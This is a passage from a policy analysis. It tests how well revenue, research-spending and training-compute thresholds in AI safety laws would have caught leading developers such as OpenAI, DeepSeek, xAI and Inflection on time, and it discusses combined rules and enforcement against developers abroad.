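|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Caught 4 months late | Caught 10 months late | Caught 0 to 10 months late? | Caught on time? | Missed for at least 27 months? |
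| Inflection, March 2024 | Wrongly caught, 32 months so far | Left out | Left out | Wrongly caught? | Left out |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Missed, 22 months so far | Missed for at least 11 months? | Missed? | Missed | Missed |
| xAI, February 2025 | Missed, 21 months so far | Caught on time | Caught on time | Caught on time | Caught on time |
| SpaceX, February 2025 | Left out | Wrongly caught | Left out | Left out | Left out |
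| Safe Superintelligence, July 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered? | Unknown | Not covered |

The revenue and research rules correctly exclude Inflection in March 2024, but for the wrong reason. They would also have excluded it the previous November, when it had just trained a model that the company ranked second in the world.

### Revenue lags behind capability

OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was $28 million, according to *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023). The revenue rule uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its qualifying revenue was about one-eighteenth of the threshold. The rule would still not have covered OpenAI that August, when it was earning around $80 million a month, or nearly $1 billion a year.

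Press reports usually give annualized revenue, which is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. The law counts what a company actually earned from January to December. If annualized revenue grows at a steady percentage rate from *a* at the start of a year to *b* at the end, the year's total is

(*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $200 million in early 2023, according to a Voronoi chart based on Epoch AI's estimates. At the start of 2024 it was about $2 billion, based on a combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The formula gives about $780 million for 2023, so the rule would have covered OpenAI from 1 January 2024. Officials could easily have expected a later date, because OpenAI itself had forecast only $200 million for 2023 (Kahn 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*). On that forecast, the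 rule would not have applied until January 2025.

The rule would have taken longer to cover Anthropic than OpenAI. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $87 million in early 2024 to about $1 billion by its end, which works out to roughly $370 million in revenue for the year. The rule would therefore have covered the company from January 2026, 22 months after Claude 3 Opus made it a leader.

Accounting choices can also decide whether a company qualifies. According to You and Bye, when customers buy a model through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its share of the payment, while Anthropic books the whole amount. If customers spent $600 million on each of two developers' models through platforms that keep 30%, one developer could report $420 million and the other $600 million, putting them on opposite sides of the threshold. California's statute refers to gross revenue, but that may not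 settle which figure counts.

The revenue rule covers xAI on time only because it counts affiliates' revenue. xAI's own annualized revenue reached $500 million during 2025, so it must have earned less than that in 2024. But SpaceX's revenue would have counted towards xAI's total because Elon Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its share listing, includes results for xAI and the social network X going back to 2023, although SpaceX did not buy them until February 2026. American accounting rules generally require this only when the same person controlled the businesses before the sale. Without the affiliate clause, xAI would have qualified about a month later, when it merged with X.

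A rule based only on revenue would have wrongly covered SpaceX. Its satellite internet business made an operating profit of $2 billion in 2024, so its revenue was far above the threshold, but SpaceX trained no leading model. The rule would also cover thousands of other large companies that train no leading models, which is why no legislature has proposed using revenue alone.

### Research spending and the value of plans

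OpenAI's documents from January 2023 projected 2022 costs of $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for everything else, according to Kahn. The total of about $545 million is an upper limit on research spending, excluding stock options, because it includes the cost of serving customers. On past spending alone, the research rule would therefore have missed OpenAI when it released GPT-4.

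Counting planned spending probably changes the result. OpenAI had originally projected $500 million in staff costs for 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics. If its computing and data costs also rose by a fifth from their 2022 level, staff, computing and data alone would have reached $1 billion. Some of that money paid for answering users, however, so the case is close. The case for 2024 is clear, because the same report put that year's training costs at up to $3 billion. The rule would have applied by January 2024 at the latest.

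xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Renting that many for a year would cost about $1.6 billion at the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed. SpaceX's filing shows that xAI and X together lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, which also suggests that xAI's research budget for that year was well over $1 billion. The comparable loss for 2024 was $1.6 billion, but the filing doesn't show how much of it came from X. Whether xAI would have been covered in February 2025 therefore depends more on its plans for 2025 than on its past spending.

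Inflection, by contrast, never came close. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) reports that the company planned to train on a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which would cost about $350 million a year at the same rental price. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the company had raised more than $1.5 billion and was still working out how to make money from its users.

DeepSeek's spending is the most disputed figure in the test. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, which excludes earlier experiments and chip purchases. In January 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, or $400 million a year over a four-year life, before electricity and salaries. The company also shared some of this equipment with the hedge fund that financed it. DeepSeek would probably have fallen below the research rule's threshold,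 but not by much.

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of what a research rule can add. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the company raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue and no product. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion in total, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, and that Safe Superintelligence expected the money to let it use ten times as much computing power within 12 months. If its computing bill was already above $100 million a year, ten times as much computing at the same prices would cost more than $1 billion a year.

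The company could therefore fall under the research rule before releasing anything, while the two rules with a revenue test would not cover it even if it trained the world's largest model. Covering such a company makes sense if a safety law is meant to address models that developers use only internally, but not if it is meant to regulate only proven leaders.

SpaceX spent $3 billion in 2025 developing its Starship rocket, so a statute that counted all research spending, not just spending on general-purpose AI, would have covered the company even before it owned xAI.

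### Training compute catches leaders early

The 10^25 FLOP rule would have caught OpenAI the earliest. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which would need about 89 days at 35% utilisation. But the 90% interval in its table *Compute-intensive models* starts at 8.2 × 10^24, below the threshold, and OpenAI never published the actual figure.

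Grok 2, trained by August 2024, probably took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 10^25 rule would have covered xAI six months before Grok 3. xAI stated that Grok 3 took around 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, which would put Grok 3 far above 10^26 FLOP.

Inflection reported that Inflection-2 took about 10^25 FLOP. Because that number is rounded, we can't tell whether a rule for models "above" 10^25 would have covered it. Inflection said its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch AI lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25, reasoning that it probably took at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. If either model did exceed the threshold, the rule would have continued to cover Inflection after its staff left, because their departure didn't change how much compute the model had used.

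DeepSeek published enough about V3, the model underneath R1, for anyone to check its compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The European Commission's formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The compute used to train DeepSeek's V3 was a third of the 10^25 threshold. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added some compute, but probably far too little to reach the threshold.

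The hybrid rule performs worst for OpenAI, the most important company in the test. GPT-4 used only about a fifth of the compute the rule requires, and no OpenAI model with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list reached 10^26. President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, when it was above every known model, and three states later put it into law. The rule would have missed the company that led the field for most of the intervening period, unless OpenAI crossed the threshold earlier with a model whose compute nobody has estimated, such as o3.

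### Results that a factor of two would change

A factor of two is a modest error for this kind of data. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores for models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

| Result | Best figure | Threshold | Would doubling or halving the figure change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10^25 rule | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 | No, but only just |
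| OpenAI, revenue rule | $780 million for 2023 | $500 million | Yes, halving it delays coverage to January 2025 |
| OpenAI, research rule | $545 million for 2022 | $1 billion | Yes, doubling it covers OpenAI without counting its plans |
| Inflection, 10^25 rule | About 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes, and so would a 1% change |
| DeepSeek, 10^25 rule | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek, research rule | $400 million, plus running costs | $1 billion | Possibly, depending on the running costs |
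| xAI, research rule | $1.6 billion for chips | $1 billion | Halving it would, if chips were its only cost |
| xAI, 10^26 test in the hybrid rule | 4.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 | No |
| SpaceX, revenue rule | Over $2 billion | $500 million | No |

Anthropic's revenue for 2024 is just as sensitive. Doubling the $370 million estimate would bring its coverage forward by a year, to January 2025.

DeepSeek's result under the revenue rule has a different weakness. In March 2025 the company calculated that its services would bring in $562,027 a day if every user paid R1's full price, and said its real revenue was much lower. The calculated figure comes to $205 million a year, and even doubling it would not change the result. But Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's fees would count too. If the fund managed $8 billion, a commonly reported figure, and charged 1%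 plus a fifth of its profits, a 26% return would earn it about $500 million. A good year for the fund could therefore have brought DeepSeek under the rule.

No test of this kind can show how companies would have behaved if the rules had existed. Inflection announced its training compute when no rule depended on the figure. With a legal threshold at 10^25, it could have stopped at 9 × 10^24 and lost little quality, or kept the number secret. A start-up close to $500 million in annual revenue in December could have delayed some sales until January.

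The cases were also chosen to be difficult, so the share of correct results in the table is not an accuracy rate. Most of the rules would have looked good if tested only on large, established companies. Google, for example, satisfied every rule except the hybrid by the end of 2023.

### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

A law that joins two conditions with "and" starts covering a company once it meets both, while a law that uses "or" starts once it meets either. The "and" law therefore misses every company that either condition alone would miss, and the "or" law wrongly covers every company that either condition alone would wrongly cover.

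Suppose each condition alone misses 10% of the companies it should cover and wrongly covers 10% of the others, and that the errors are independent. A rule that requires both conditions would miss 19% and wrongly cover 1%, while a rule that requires only one of them would miss 1% and wrongly cover 19%. Real errors are not independent, because a company with little revenue also tends to have little money for training, so the second condition usually corrects fewer mistakes than in this example.

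Pairing the 10^25 rule with the revenue or research rule gives these results:

| Combined rule | OpenAI | Inflection | SpaceX | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 and revenue | Caught 10 months late | Left out | Left out | Not covered |
| 10^25 or revenue | Caught on time? | Wrongly caught? | Wrongly caught | Unknown |
| 10^25 and research | Caught 0 to 10 months late? | Left out | Left out | Unknown |
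| 10^25 or research | Caught on time? | Wrongly caught? | Left out | Probably covered? |

All four combinations would have covered xAI on time. If the aim is to cover leaders early, "10^25 or research" does best on these cases, since Inflection is the only company it covers whose inclusion is doubtful. "10^25 and research" suits a legislature that would rather wait some months than supervise a company that has lost its team.

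The 10^25 rule also catches the Saudi oil company Aramco, which trained a model with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Nvidia, which trained one with 1.8 × 10^25. Neither model led the field, but both companies easily pass the revenue test, so "10^25 and revenue" would cover them while exempting Inflection. An "and research" condition might exempt Aramco, depending on its AI budget, but Nvidia spends billions of dollars a year on research and could dispute for years how much of that counts.

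On the central estimates, DeepSeek met none of the five conditions, so no combination of them would have covered it in January 2025. Lowering the compute threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek, but also 01.AI, whose Yi-Lightning model Epoch AI places just under 10^25 and which was giving up on large models that same month. A legislature could instead add a different kind of condition with "or", such as a test score or a regulator's power to designate a company on other evidence.

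### Reaching developers abroad

Any rule that covered DeepSeek would have to be enforced against a company in Hangzhou. All five rules face this obstacle, since no trigger gives a government power over a company with no staff or assets in its territory, and courts in one country generally refuse to collect another country's regulatory fines. American officials would not have this problem with Safe Superintelligence, which has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes.

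The EU regulates any company that puts a model on its market, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, but the AI Act exempts open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. R1 was free to download under a permissive licence and was well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so DeepSeek would probably not have needed a representative, which would have left officials with no one in the EU to hold responsible.

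Italy's privacy regulator ran into this problem within days of R1's release. When it asked how DeepSeek handled personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights.

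A government has more control over the companies that distribute a foreign model than over its developer. The American law on TikTok worked through app stores and hosting companies. Microsoft and Amazon were offering DeepSeek's R1 on their cloud services by the end of January 2025, and a law could require such companies to host only models whose developers meet certain duties. This could affect most commercial use, but it would not stop people from running copies they had already downloaded.

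Foreign developers are also harder to measure. An American regulator can demand xAI's accounts, but it would need DeepSeek's cooperation to verify that company's revenue or research budget. DeepSeek's compute is easier to estimate only because the company chose to publish V3's design and the size of its training data. A legal threshold would give DeepSeek and every other foreign developer a reason to stop publishing such details.
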